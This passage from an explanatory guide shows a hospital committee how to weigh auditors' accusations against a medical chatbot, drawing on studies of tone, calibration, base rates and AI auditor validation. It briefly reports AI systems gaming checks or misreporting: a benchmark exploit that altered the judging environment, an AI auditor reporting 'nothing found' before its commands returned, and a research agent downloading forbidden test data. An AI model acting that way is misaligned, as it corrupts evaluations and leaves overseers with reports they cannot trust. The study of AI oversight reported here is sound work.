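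*Keep Calm in Heated Debates* (Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment, in which 222 trainee teachers read a newspaper article about two researchers arguing over an invented vocabulary-training program. Those who read an uncivil version rated both researchers lower on expertise, integrity and benevolence than the other readers did, but thought the findings would be just as useful in the classroom. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, but could have missed a small one. Both researchers were uncivil, so their manner gave readers no reason to side with either.

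These experiments can't show whether hostile people are less accurate, because the experimenters wrote the hostile words themselves. There appears to be no published study of whether hostile auditors make more false accusations than polite ones. The closest evidence comes from news and social media. *Misinformation and harmful language are interconnected, rather than distinct, challenges* (Mosleh, Cole and Rand, 2024) used software to score 14,617 headlines for insulting, disrespectful or very negative language. Professional fact-checkers had rated each headline true or false, and the false ones scored 0.19 standard deviations higher than the true ones.

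That difference is small. If the scores followed a normal curve, language harsher than 80% of true headlines would be about 1.3 times as common among false headlines as among true ones. Applying that ratio to the neutral auditor's accusation would lower the committee's belief in the fault from 43% to about 37%. This estimate is rough, because most headlines contained no harmful language and headlines are not audit findings. Mosleh and colleagues conclude that the link is too weak for harmful language to be a useful sign of falsehood.

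They also studied 6,832 Twitter users and found that those who shared news from less trustworthy outlets used harsher language, even in posts unrelated to news. This gives some support to the idea that angry critics are often careless. But the link accounts for less than 2% of the variation between users, and the trustworthiness ratings describe outlets rather than individual stories.

### Attacks on the developer's character

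An auditor may go further and accuse the developer of dishonesty. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared such accusations with criticism of the evidence. In the study, 439 American students and then 199 other adults each read 12 invented or unfamiliar scientific claims, six alone and six followed by a criticism. One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. The table shows how much each criticism lowered agreement with the claim on a six-point scale.

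| Criticism | Students | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as having no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with very low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
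| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The effects of the first four criticisms did not reliably differ from one another, and the last two had no reliable effect. So an auditor may persuade the committee as much by writing that the developer once faked a test as by finding a flaw in the current test. The developer can use the same method by pointing out who employs the auditor.

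Participants seem to have cared more about honesty than competence, although in the source model the auditor's competence usually matters more than the direction of its bias. But participants may have been responding to the better evidence, since the charges of fabrication came from an official investigation and the charge of sloppiness was only colleagues' opinion.

*Source Related Argumentation Found in Science Websites* (Barnes, Neumann and Draznin-Nagy, 2020) provides some evidence on whether people who make personal attacks tend to be wrong. The study counted criticisms of sources in 69 web pages on four disputed topics. Pages that opposed mainstream science had 107.6 criticisms per 10,000 words, and pages that agreed with it had 40.6. The gap varied greatly by topic. On climate change the figures were 161.5 and 4.2, but on genetically modified food they were 56.6 and 59.0, so personal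 attacks would not have helped a reader tell which side agreed with mainstream science on that topic. The sample was small, one person selected the passages, and the counts include criticism of tests and measurements as well as of people.

The most common type of attack alleged bad conduct, usually lying or withholding information. People who reject an expert consensus have to explain why the experts disagree with them, and concealment is a convenient explanation. An auditor who contradicts the developer's own test results also has to explain the disagreement, whether or not the auditor is right. The committee should therefore check an allegation of lying separately. If documents prove it, the committee should trust the developer's unsupported word less, but the proof won't make the pharmacist's transcripts any more or less reliable.

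### Confidence and fluency

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on what happens when a confident witness makes a mistake. In the example the British Psychological Society describes, two witnesses gave evidence about a car accident, and participants at first believed the more confident one more. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants believed the less confident one more.

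In two experiments by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, participants chose between opposing witnesses, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed. Participants were judging calibration, which is how well a person's confidence matches how often that person is right. This seems sensible, because laboratory tests have found that people who are overconfident about what they witnessed also tend to be overconfident about general knowledge. If the auditor's report exaggerates a claim the committee can check, the committee has some reason to doubt the claims it can't.

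The first step should be to find out who exaggerated. Cohere's mistake about *The Leaderboard Illusion* was on a web page, not in the paper, and whoever writes the publicity may not have run the tests.

A fluent argument is harder to assess because its missing steps can be hard to notice. A report might describe a dangerous dose in one conversation and then conclude that every patient is in danger, without any evidence about how often patients have such conversations. Good prose may come from careful thought, but it may equally come from a good editor or a language model. The committee can test the argument by listing each conclusion beside the observation that supports it and noting which conclusions have no support.

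### The argument over civility

Hostility may damage an audit, and politeness may work better, but neither is a reason to think a rude auditor's finding is less likely to be true. An article on Philosophy News argues that incivility lets people avoid justifying their views and answering criticism, and that vulnerable people are often the first to leave a hostile discussion. In an audit, the developer's engineers might stop answering questions. *Peer correction of misinformation on social media* (2023) reports a survey in which people who more often corrected others politely were more likely to report success, while rude corrections were associated with damaged relationships.

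An auditor may also be angry because they found something serious, or because they warned the developer and got no answer. But auditors who are wrong get angry at being ignored too, and a developer that checks a false claim and finds nothing may not bother to reply. Anger at being ignored is evidence of a fault only if it accompanies true findings more often than false ones, and nobody seems to have measured this. The auditor's correspondence with the developer is more useful, because it may show whether the developer ever ran the auditor's prompts.

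Demanding politeness also tends to favour the party being criticised. A developer can pay lawyers and communications staff to write a calm denial, while a researcher or patient who has seen a dangerous dose may have no such help. The developer can also complain about the tone without discussing the prompts. Pressure over tone can affect how clearly an auditor writes, as may have happened when METR and Redwood Research revised their Hugging Face report after OpenAI's feedback.

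The committee can reasonably ask everyone to be civil in meetings, but it should not make civility a condition of investigating. As with motive, any discount for hostility applies only to claims the committee has not yet checked, and the evidence from headlines would justify lowering the estimate by a few percentage points at most.

### Rewriting a finding in neutral words

The committee can have the tone removed from a finding before reading it, since telling members to ignore the tone probably won't work. Someone who will not judge the finding rewrites it in plain words, and the auditor confirms that the meaning is the same. A second person, who has not seen the original, estimates from the rewrite how likely the fault is and how soon the hospital should test for it. A third person answers the same questions from the original.

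Suppose the auditor wrote:

> This company is gambling with patients' lives and knows it. Its so-called safety team has already lied about testing once. If you tell the chatbot you have liver disease, ask how much paracetamol to take and complain twice about the answer, it gives you a dangerous dose. It did this in 7 of our 20 attempts on 3 March. There is no doubt whatsoever that it does this constantly. We warned them the next day and they couldn't be bothered to reply.

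The neutral version might be:

> A user tells the chatbot that they have liver disease, asks how much paracetamol to take and objects twice to the answer. In 7 of 20 attempts on 3 March, the chatbot then recommended a dose the auditor considers dangerous. The auditor says it told the developer on 4 March and received no reply.

The committee keeps the unanswered warning because it can check it. It lists the claims that the developer lied about testing and knows about the danger as separate allegations, and adds the statement that the chatbot does this "constantly" to a record of the auditor's confidence. The chatbot failed in seven of 20 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 59% for its failure rate on this prompt. The auditor has therefore found a serious problem and exaggerated it.

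If the person who read the original thinks the fault is 70% likely to be real and the person who read the neutral version thinks it is 45% likely, the committee should ask the first reader what justifies the higher figure. If the neutral version left out a fact, the committee should restore it and let the second reader give a new estimate. If the first reader can point only to the forceful language, the committee should use the lower figure. The first reader may also give the lower estimate if the angry tone put them off.

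The two readers might have disagreed even if they had read the same words. When a report has several findings, the committee can separate this disagreement from the effect of tone by giving one reader half of the findings in their original wording and the rest in neutral wording, and giving the other reader the reverse. Suppose one reader's confidence averages 60% for the original versions and 50% for the neutral ones, while the other's averages 50% and 40%. The original wording then seems to add about ten points for both readers, and the first reader is generally ten points more willing to believe a finding. These averages are rough when there are only a few findings.

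The developer's reply needs the same neutral rewording. "These baseless smears come from a bitter competitor" becomes "The developer disputes the finding and says that the auditor works for a competitor." The reworded version makes it obvious that the developer hasn't said which prompt or dose is wrong. Like the experiments on tone, this method changes the wording and keeps the content the same, but whether it makes reviewers more accurate is an open question.

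### When manner should count

The auditor's stated confidence is useful when the committee can compare it with the auditor's past claims. Suppose the auditor has called 40 earlier findings certain, and later checks confirmed 24 and refuted 16. When this auditor calls a new finding certain, the committee should start from about a 60% chance that it is correct, with a 95% interval of roughly 43% to 75%. If there were only ten earlier findings and checks confirmed six, the interval would be about 26% to 88%, which is too wide to help much.

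A Brier score measures how much the overconfidence reduces the accuracy of the auditor's stated probabilities. For each claim, the committee squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. If "certain" means 95%, the auditor's score on the 40 findings is 0.36. The auditor would have scored better by stating 60% for every finding (0.24), or even 50% (0.25).

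The auditor's confidence may still help to rank its findings. If checks confirmed 60% of the findings it called "certain" and only 20% of those it called "possible", the committee can read the two words as those probabilities and test the "certain" findings first. A written record makes it easier to compare the auditor's confidence with its accuracy, which seems to take some skill. According to *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults marked down informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, but children aged five and six did not.

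The record should use the confidence the auditor first expressed. Research by Wixted and Wells, reported in Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications*, suggests that an eyewitness's confidence is informative only at the first identification. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a hesitant witness can sound more confident after an officer says the choice was clearly right, and a jury may then convict because of that confidence. An auditor may likewise become more certain after months of public argument and praise from supporters, without running another test. The auditor's original notes or first private message to the developer are therefore better evidence than a later interview.

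The committee can use the same record to check whether this auditor's findings are less reliable when its tone is hostile. If checks confirmed its angry findings as often as its calm ones, the committee can ignore the anger. If they confirmed the angry ones much less often, the committee has a reason to trust the next angry report less.

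## Measuring how often an AI auditor's accusations are right

To learn how often a human auditor is right, the committee has to wait for other people to check the auditor's past findings, and it may end up with only a few dozen results. An AI auditor is easier to test, because in a day testers can run it on hundreds of cases with known answers and count the faults it misses and the sound cases it accuses. The committee can ask for the sensitivity and false-positive rate measured this way, which it would have to guess for a human auditor.

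Suppose the hospital has tried the chatbot with a small group of patients. An AI auditor has read the logs of 10,000 conversations and flagged 400 for dangerous advice. The committee wants to know how many of those 400 flags are right.

### How testers measure an AI auditor

Testers usually start with cases they believe are sound and plant faults in some of them. They run the auditor on all the cases without telling it which ones they altered. People then read what it flagged, because the auditor may have found something other than the planted fault, and a case the testers thought was sound may not be.

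*From Prose to Properties* (2026) reports a test of this kind on the evidence behind research claims. The researchers planted 553 faults in the evidence and gave it to two AI judges (language models that evaluate other work) and to an ordinary program that applies fixed rules. The program caught all 553. One AI judge caught 342, or 62%, and the other, which had a calculator, caught 319. A fixed rule is probably the better tool for any fault it can detect. The hospital could write a program that compares every dose in the logs with the maximum in a drug table, and use the AI auditor for advice that no table covers.

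Neither judge raised a false alarm on the 19 sound cases in that test. This is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate, because an auditor that wrongly flags 15% of sound cases still has about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 19. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers need 299 sound cases with no false alarms, by the same arithmetic as for the pharmacist's repeated prompts. Testers can plant faults with little effort, but someone has to read a case carefully to establish that it is sound.

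### What an accusation is worth at different base rates

Some medical AI systems consist of several AI agents that play different specialists, discuss a patient and agree on an answer. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, built an AI auditor that looks for ten kinds of failure in these discussions, such as accepting an answer because of an agent's role despite contrary evidence. Three medical experts judged each of 400 cases, and the researchers compared the auditor's judgments with the majority view. The auditor's average sensitivity was 0.965 and its average specificity was 0.808, which means it wrongly flagged an average of 19.2% of sound cases.

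The likelihood ratio of an accusation from an auditor with these rates is 0.965 / 0.192, or about 5. The table shows the auditor's results for 1,000 cases.

| Share of cases with the fault | True accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 483 | 96 | 83% |
| One in ten | 97 | 173 | 36% |
| One in a hundred | 10 | 190 | 5% |

As in the example of the thousand chatbots, the auditor is equally good in every row and only the base rate changes. In the last row, a more sensitive auditor would barely help, since only 5% of its accusations would be right even if it caught every fault. For half of the accusations to be right at that base rate, the auditor's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1%.

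Tests often contain a much higher share of faults than real work does, which makes an auditor's accusations look more reliable than they will be in use. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that carries out research and AI auditors that examine its records. The researchers gave an auditor sets of 50 claims from a research report, with 25 falsified in each set, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.965. F1 combines sensitivity, the share of false claims the auditor catches, with precision, the share of its accusations that are right. If both were 96.5%, the auditor would wrongly flag 3.5% of true claims. At those rates, only about 22% of its accusations would be right in a report with one false claim in a hundred.

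The base rate also matters when the committee reads a validation study, because the way researchers pick cases can change the error rates they measure. For each of the ten failures, Zhu and colleagues drew 20 cases that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it had passed. Sampling by the auditor's verdict directly measures how many flags are right, and the experts confirmed 152 of 200, or 76%. They also found that the auditor had missed the failure in 6 of the 200 cases it had passed, or 3%.

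In ordinary use the auditor flags some failures in far fewer than half of cases. For example, it flagged agents for neglecting contradictions in only 5.48% of cases. If the average figures held for that failure, so that 76% of flags were right and 3% of unflagged cases contained the failure, the auditor would catch only about 60% of the real instances, because there are so many more unflagged cases than flagged ones. Its false-positive rate would be about 1.4%. The published detection and false-positive rates, 0.965 and 0.192, therefore reflect the mix of cases in the sample more than the auditor's performance in ordinary use. The table is correct for any auditor that really has those rates, but for the medical auditor on similar discussions, 76% is the better estimate of how often a flag is right. For any validation study, the committee should ask whether the researchers chose the cases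 before or after the auditor gave its verdict.

The average of 76% also covers large differences between types of accusation. The scores that Zhu and colleagues give for individual failures imply that the experts confirmed 19 of 20 accusations that an agent had the wrong speciality for the case, 13 of 20 that an agent had invented a fact, and 12 of 20 that an agent had failed to use specialist knowledge. The experts often disagreed among themselves. Their agreement was 0.631 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a minority of them may have accepted some of the accusations counted as false. The hospital's AI auditor will probably be more reliable when it says that the chatbot gave 6 grams of a drug than when it says that the chatbot sounded too reassuring.

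### False alarms that turn out to be true

When an auditor flags a case that testers had labelled sound, the label may be wrong. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports a test on scientific results with 49 reporting faults, 25 fabricated results and 74 clean items. A set of fixed rules caught all 49 reporting faults, where the files contradicted one another, but none of the fabrications, where every file agreed. The AI auditor read each item four times and flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications, 21 of them for a sound reason. It worked out the results from the code and inputs, and in one case got 1 where the report gave 1,000.

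The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 clean items, an apparent false-positive rate of 16%. The researchers read the 12 flags and decided that eight were right. Most of the eight concerned a sentence about which inputs a program had used, and that sentence was false in several of the supposedly clean items. With those items reclassified, the false-positive rate falls to about 6% and the likelihood ratio of an accusation rises from about 6 to about 15. The researchers made these judgments after seeing the results, so they may have been generous to the auditor, but the mistake about the inputs is easy to verify.

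The uncertainty is much larger in *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), which simulated office work shared by several AI agents. In one scenario, customer service agents each grant a credit within their own limit, but the credits together exceed the company's cap. The researchers gave an AI auditor the records of 100 runs. The failure that the scenario was meant to provoke had occurred in 44 of them. The auditor flagged all 44, and also 33 of the other 56. If all 33 flags were false, its false-positive rate would be 59%.

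Ma and colleagues examined four of those 33 flagged runs in detail and concluded that each contained a different kind of real problem. In one, an assistant told an employee that the personnel department had confirmed a colleague's transfer, although it had not. The researchers chose these four because the evidence was easy to trace, so they are weak evidence about the other 29. In a separate audit of repaired workflows, the researchers judged all 30 findings that fell outside the planted faults, and classified 14 as related risks, 14 as operational failures and two as unproven leads. An AI reviewer also judged that the records supported all 37 findings that the auditor had filed on the original 56 runs.

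The real false-positive rate is therefore probably far below 59%. But the people who built the auditor judged the 30 findings, and another language model reviewed the 37. Independent readers would have to go through all 33 flagged runs to settle the figure. They would also have to decide which problems matter, because some of the operational failures were as minor as a duplicate request for approval. The hospital's committee should count accurate flags about misspelt medicines separately from those about fatal doses.

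### Audits of benchmarks that people had already reviewed

An auditor can be right about many things that nobody needs to fix. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI auditors to look for mistakes in benchmarks, which are tests of AI systems. The auditors compared each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and software environment, and reported contradictions between them.

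In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, the audits found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed. One task told the AI system to use the wrong data file. Another asked for a list of molecules in a chemical notation called SMILES, but the scoring program looked for the drugs' names. Several rounds of human review had missed these defects. The best single model found ten of the 12 from the task files alone, but those 12 include only defects that the audits had found, so this result doesn't measure sensitivity.

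The second benchmark, BIXBench, is a fairer test. Experts had independently revised 17 of its 50 bioinformatics tasks, and Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 separate issues. Five AI models together identified 20 of the 24 exactly, and the best single model identified 13. The five models produced 383 findings, which the researchers sorted as follows.

| Type of finding | Number |
|---|---|
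| Matched an issue that the experts had corrected, exactly or in part | 111 |
| Pointed to a strong possible contradiction that the experts had not listed | 24 |
| Complained about the scoring without showing that it did any harm | 112 |
| Disputed a scientific choice that was defensible | 48 |
| Asked for information that the test environment already supplied | 44 |
| Asked for a valid clarification that would not affect scores | 44 |

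About a third of the findings, those in the first two rows, were clearly worth an expert's time. The 24 possible contradictions came down to five distinct problems, because several models had reported the same ones. In one, the reference solution left out two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models reported this, and the experts had not listed it. Tu and colleagues call these five problems strong possibilities and do not count them as confirmed defects.

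The auditors attached a confidence to each finding. Findings with a confidence of 0.8 or more got the label "Confirmed", and lower ones got "Likely" or "Possible". The confidences are the model's own estimates, and Tu and colleagues warn that neither they nor the severity labels are calibrated. "Confirmed" therefore means that the model gave the finding a high confidence, whether or not anybody checked it. If the hospital's auditor uses such labels, the committee can treat them like a human auditor's "certain" and check a sample to find out how often each label is right.

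### Asking for a working demonstration

An auditor can support an accusation by running a test that demonstrates the flaw. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on three benchmarks for AI agents without solving any of the tasks. One of the three was SWE-bench Pro, the coding test that OpenAI had audited. The exploit worked because the official judging programs ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its code could modify, and accepted the output. A reader who runs the exploit and sees the perfect score doesn't have to rely on the reasoning of whoever reported the flaw.

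A demonstration can also be wrong. In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues had AI agents write programs to judge whether other agents had completed a task correctly. When these programs were wrong, they had usually rejected correct work. So when a test written by an AI auditor fails, the test itself may be at fault. Before using a benchmark's official judging programs as an answer key, the researchers checked that they accepted a known correct solution, rejected known wrong ones and returned the same result in three runs. The pharmacist can similarly check the AI auditor's test for dangerous doses by first running it on conversations in which the dose was certainly safe.

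Researchers who study software vulnerabilities can compare an auditor's findings with public records of known flaws, but this takes a lot of reading, so they sometimes use an AI judge. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes a check on such a judge. Two doctoral students in security labelled a random sample of 50 findings without seeing the judge's decisions, and agreed with each other on all 50. The judge's decisions matched theirs on 48, and it rejected the other two, which the students had accepted. The researchers also read every match the judge had accepted and found one mistake.

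This is good evidence that an AI judge can determine whether a finding describes a known vulnerability. But a newly discovered vulnerability will not match anything in the records, so this method cannot distinguish it from a false alarm. Someone has to read the code or see the attack work to do that.

### Whether better models make fewer false accusations

Ma and colleagues gave four AI models the same 100 office records. The models had to submit a structured report that cited specific steps in the record. The researchers also reran the first model with a short prompt that let it report in free text. In the last column, a citation counts as traceable if the step exists and the quotation matches, even if the step doesn't prove the accusation.

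| AI auditor | Flagged, of 44 runs with the expected failure | Flagged, of 56 runs without it | Findings with traceable citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, structured report | 44 | 33 | 80 of 81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, structured report | 44 | 28 | 83 of 85 |
| Kimi K2.6, structured report | 41 | 22 | 70 of 73 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning, structured report | 18 | 10 | 21 of 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, free text | 43 | 42 | 42 of 87 |

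The first three models differed little in how many failures they caught. When GPT-5.6 Sol could write freely, it flagged more of the runs without the expected failure, and a reader could trace only about half of its findings to the record. The setup that required citations also gave the model extra tools and a check before submission, so the citation rule may not explain the whole difference. The committee still gains a lot by asking for the conversation number and exact words behind each flag.

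An AI auditor can make few false accusations because it has hardly looked, and a reviewer can check for this in its logs. Grok 4.20 Reasoning flagged the fewest runs that lacked the expected failure, but its logs show that it issued commands to inspect the records and reported finding nothing before the results arrived.

Access to good records can matter more than the choice of model. Queen and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-5.6 as auditors. The three versions performed almost equally well when the research records were well organised, but the gaps between them grew when the records were messier. When the strongest version had only the final report and no records, its F1 score fell from 0.965 to 0.268. In one set of records from another AI research system, a falsified report gave a figure of 58.7% instead of the true 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant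 summary pointed to another file instead of giving the true figure.

The software around the model also matters. Zhang and colleagues gave the same language model to seven standard agent programs, which supply a model with tools and instructions, and had each write judging programs for a set of customer service tasks. Agreement with the official verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If the reported error rate for the hospital's AI auditor is low, the committee should therefore ask whether the testers measured it with the same model, instructions, tools and access to records as the hospital will use.

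### Whether AI criticism helps human reviewers

A reviewer can use an AI auditor as an assistant and still make the final judgment. OpenAI did early work on this idea with a model that criticised code. Tu and colleagues cite the resulting paper, *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (2024), as evidence that AI critics can find defects that people have missed.

Queen and colleagues planted 36 errors in a research paper that an AI system had produced, leaving out the most obvious errors and those that nobody could be expected to find in an hour. They then gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour each to find mistakes. Four, chosen at random, had the paper, the code, the AI system's detailed records and an AI auditor that could answer questions about all of these. The other four had only the paper and the code.

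| | With the AI auditor and records | With the paper and code only |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 8.25 | 5.25 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 3.50 | 0.25 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 14 of 33 | 1 of 21 |

Queen and colleagues summarise this as 14 times more errors, but the second group found only one planted error in total. If it had found two, the ratio would have been seven. The help still made a substantial difference, since everyone worked on the same paper for the same time. Even with help, the average participant found only about a tenth of the planted errors.

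The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the AI auditor, because the first group also had records that the second group lacked, and the researchers had told the second group not to use AI tools. Most reviewers in 2026 could at least paste the code into an ordinary chatbot, so the practical benefit of a dedicated auditor is probably smaller than the measured improvement. It is also unclear how many of the first group's accusations were right, because the researchers scored only matches with the planted errors. The other 19 findings could be real mistakes in the paper or false alarms.

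One participant helped the AI auditor correct a mistaken accusation. The auditor had flagged a statistic in the paper as inconsistent. After the participant pointed to evidence in a figure, it concluded that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew the accusation. The auditor was also useful outside the experiment, where it discovered that the AI research system had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid, and traced the download to a particular round of work. The researchers went back to an earlier copy and repeated the work with stricter controls.

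### Checking a sample of four hundred accusations

AI auditors can make accusations much faster than people can check them. Tu and colleagues' five models audited 50 benchmark tasks in under 12 minutes for less than $15. The researchers then sorted the 272 findings that did not match the experts' revisions in under an hour, or about 13 seconds each. They say they could dismiss most at a glance because the models cited evidence for every finding. Checking may take the hospital much longer. If the pharmacist needs 20 minutes to read a conversation and look up the patient's other medicines, checking 400 accusations will take more than three working weeks, and the auditor could produce another 400 overnight.

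The committee should first merge duplicates. Tu and colleagues instruct their auditors to treat two findings as one if a single fix would remove both. If 60 of the 400 flags concern the same wrong entry for paracetamol, the hospital has one fault to correct and 60 conversations to follow up.

The pharmacist can then check a random sample of the flags. A computer should choose the sample, because the first 50 flags on the auditor's list may be its best ones. The pharmacist should not see the auditor's confidence or severity labels until after judging each conversation. Suppose the committee finds no duplicates, and the pharmacist spends about 17 hours checking 50 flags and confirms 10. The best estimate is that 20% of the accusations are right, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 34%. Between 40 and 135 of the 400 flagged conversations probably contain dangerous advice.

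Whether to check the remaining 350 flags depends on what a missed fault would cost. If a check costs £20 of the pharmacist's time and overlooking a dangerous conversation costs £1,000 on average, a check is worthwhile whenever the flag has more than a 2% chance of being right. At 20%, the hospital should check them all, and the sample is mainly useful for estimating how much staff time to set aside. If the auditor labelled most of the ten confirmed flags "high confidence", the pharmacist should read the remaining flags with that label first.

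Finding no correct flags in a sample would not always justify discarding the rest. If the pharmacist checked 50 flags and all were false alarms, the true share of correct flags could still be nearly 6%, which would mean about 20 dangerous conversations among the 350 unread ones. The committee might accept that risk if the flags were about spelling, but not if they were about doses.

The pharmacist should also read some of the 9,600 conversations that the auditor did not flag, because checking only its accusations can't reveal what it missed. If the pharmacist reads 200 of these unflagged conversations and finds no dangerous advice, the rate among them could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 140 of the 9,600. The auditor has probably caught about 80 dangerous conversations, so it may have missed more than it found.

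## Checking whether an AI auditor reached its finding independently

Suppose a second AI auditor reads the hospital's logs and agrees with the first that the chatbot gave dangerous advice in a flagged conversation. The second finding may add much less evidence than the first. The second auditor may have seen the flag and repeated it, or both may have made the same mistake separately because they run on similar models or look up doses in the same faulty table. Mistakes shared for such reasons are called correlated errors. An auditor can also share errors with the system it audits, and will then tend to miss that system's faults.

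### Repeating an accusation

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, looked for repetition in a simulated supply chain. Six AI agents each handled one step, from certifying the raw material to receiving the goods at a shop, and filed a report. In half of the runs, Arslan planted one fault at one of the first five steps, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. An agent that noticed a problem could raise an alarm and name the step where it thought the problem began. An AI auditor on a different model then read the reports and the initial paperwork and had to say whether there was a fault and where it came from.

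The auditor accused nobody in 7,996 sound runs where every agent was silent. In sound runs where an agent had raised a false alarm, it named an innocent party 34.4% of the time when the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and 62.6% when they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It rejected many false alarms, so it was not simply copying the agents, but it made false accusations only in runs where an agent had already raised an alarm.

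A tester who used only the silent runs would have measured a false-positive rate of zero. The hospital's auditor could likewise have a low false-positive rate on clean logs and a much higher one when it also reads patients' complaints or another auditor's flags. The committee should therefore ask whether any of the sound cases used to validate the auditor came with a false complaint.

The auditor's instructions can also contain a hidden accusation. In an earlier trial, Arslan's instructions stated that someone had introduced a defect. The auditor agreed in 62.3% and 83.3% of the sound runs where every agent was silent. Arslan treats these figures only as a measure of obedience. A committee that asks its auditor to "find the dangerous doses" could accidentally have the same effect.

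In runs with a real fault, Arslan measured how often the auditor traced it to the right step. The table splits these runs by whether any agent had named that step.

| Agents' model | Had any agent named the right step? | Auditor's accuracy from the reports | From the same reports without the agents' suspected step | From the raw documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
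| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

The auditor was right 4.1% of the time, well below the 20% expected from guessing at random among the five possible steps. A lack of information alone would not explain a result worse than chance, so the agents' wrong suggestions seem to have led the auditor away from the right answer.

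To test this explanation, Arslan deleted the line giving the agent's suspected origin from each report and left the observations unchanged (fourth column). Where the agents had been wrong, the auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2%, although it had less to read. This was still below the 60.3% it reached from the raw documents, so the line was only part of the problem.

Deleting the line also lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7% in runs where the agents had been right, because the auditor lost a good hint. On these figures, deletion improves overall accuracy only if the agents are wrong in more than about 26% of runs (25% for the Claude Haiku agents). The GPT-4.1 Mini agents missed the right step in about 60% of runs, so removing their conclusions helped. The Claude Haiku agents missed it in 27%, close to the break-even point, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

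These results come from a single-author preprint, and the tasks were synthetic. The study's registered hypothesis was that telling agents they share responsibility makes them raise fewer alarms as more companies join the chain, and the data did not support it. The false-alarm and deletion results come from exploratory analyses outside the registered plan, and the grouping in the table depends on what the agents happened to write.

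Arslan repeated the deletion with other auditors and in a second setting, a simulated software supply chain. With two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the deletion raised accuracy by 8.5 to 39 percentage points where the agents had been wrong. In the software setting, the gains were 48 and 61 points, with no clear loss where the agents had been right. The harm from wrong suggestions therefore looks fairly general, but the size of the effect varies too much to predict for a hospital.

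### The effective number of auditors

Auditors that never see one another's findings can still make the same mistakes. The usual measure of this is the correlation ρ between their errors. At ρ = 0, one auditor's mistake on a case tells the committee nothing about whether another auditor is wrong on it too. At ρ = 1, they are always wrong on the same cases. A panel of *n* auditors then carries as much information as this number of independent ones:

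effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where interviewing five people in one household reveals less about a town than interviewing five strangers. If each auditor errs with probability *p*, the average error of *n* auditors has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). If the auditors were independent, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*) divided by their number. Setting the two variances equal and solving for the number of independent auditors gives the formula.

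Five auditors with ρ = 0.5 count as 5 / 3, or about 1.7, independent auditors. A hundred count as 1.98, and a panel of any size counts as fewer than two, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this formula to AI auditors, using a finding from Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes. Kohli's judges did a different task from auditing. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander rounded this to two and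 calculated a correlation of 0.44 from the rounded figure. They describe the result as indicative for auditing and say they have not re-examined how Kohli derived the original figure.

Kohli's panel got 72.0% of answers right by majority vote, and its best member got 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the pairs and were wrong on 9% of those, whereas independent judges would almost never be unanimous and wrong. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. People share errors too, and Kohli estimates that ten human annotators have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset.

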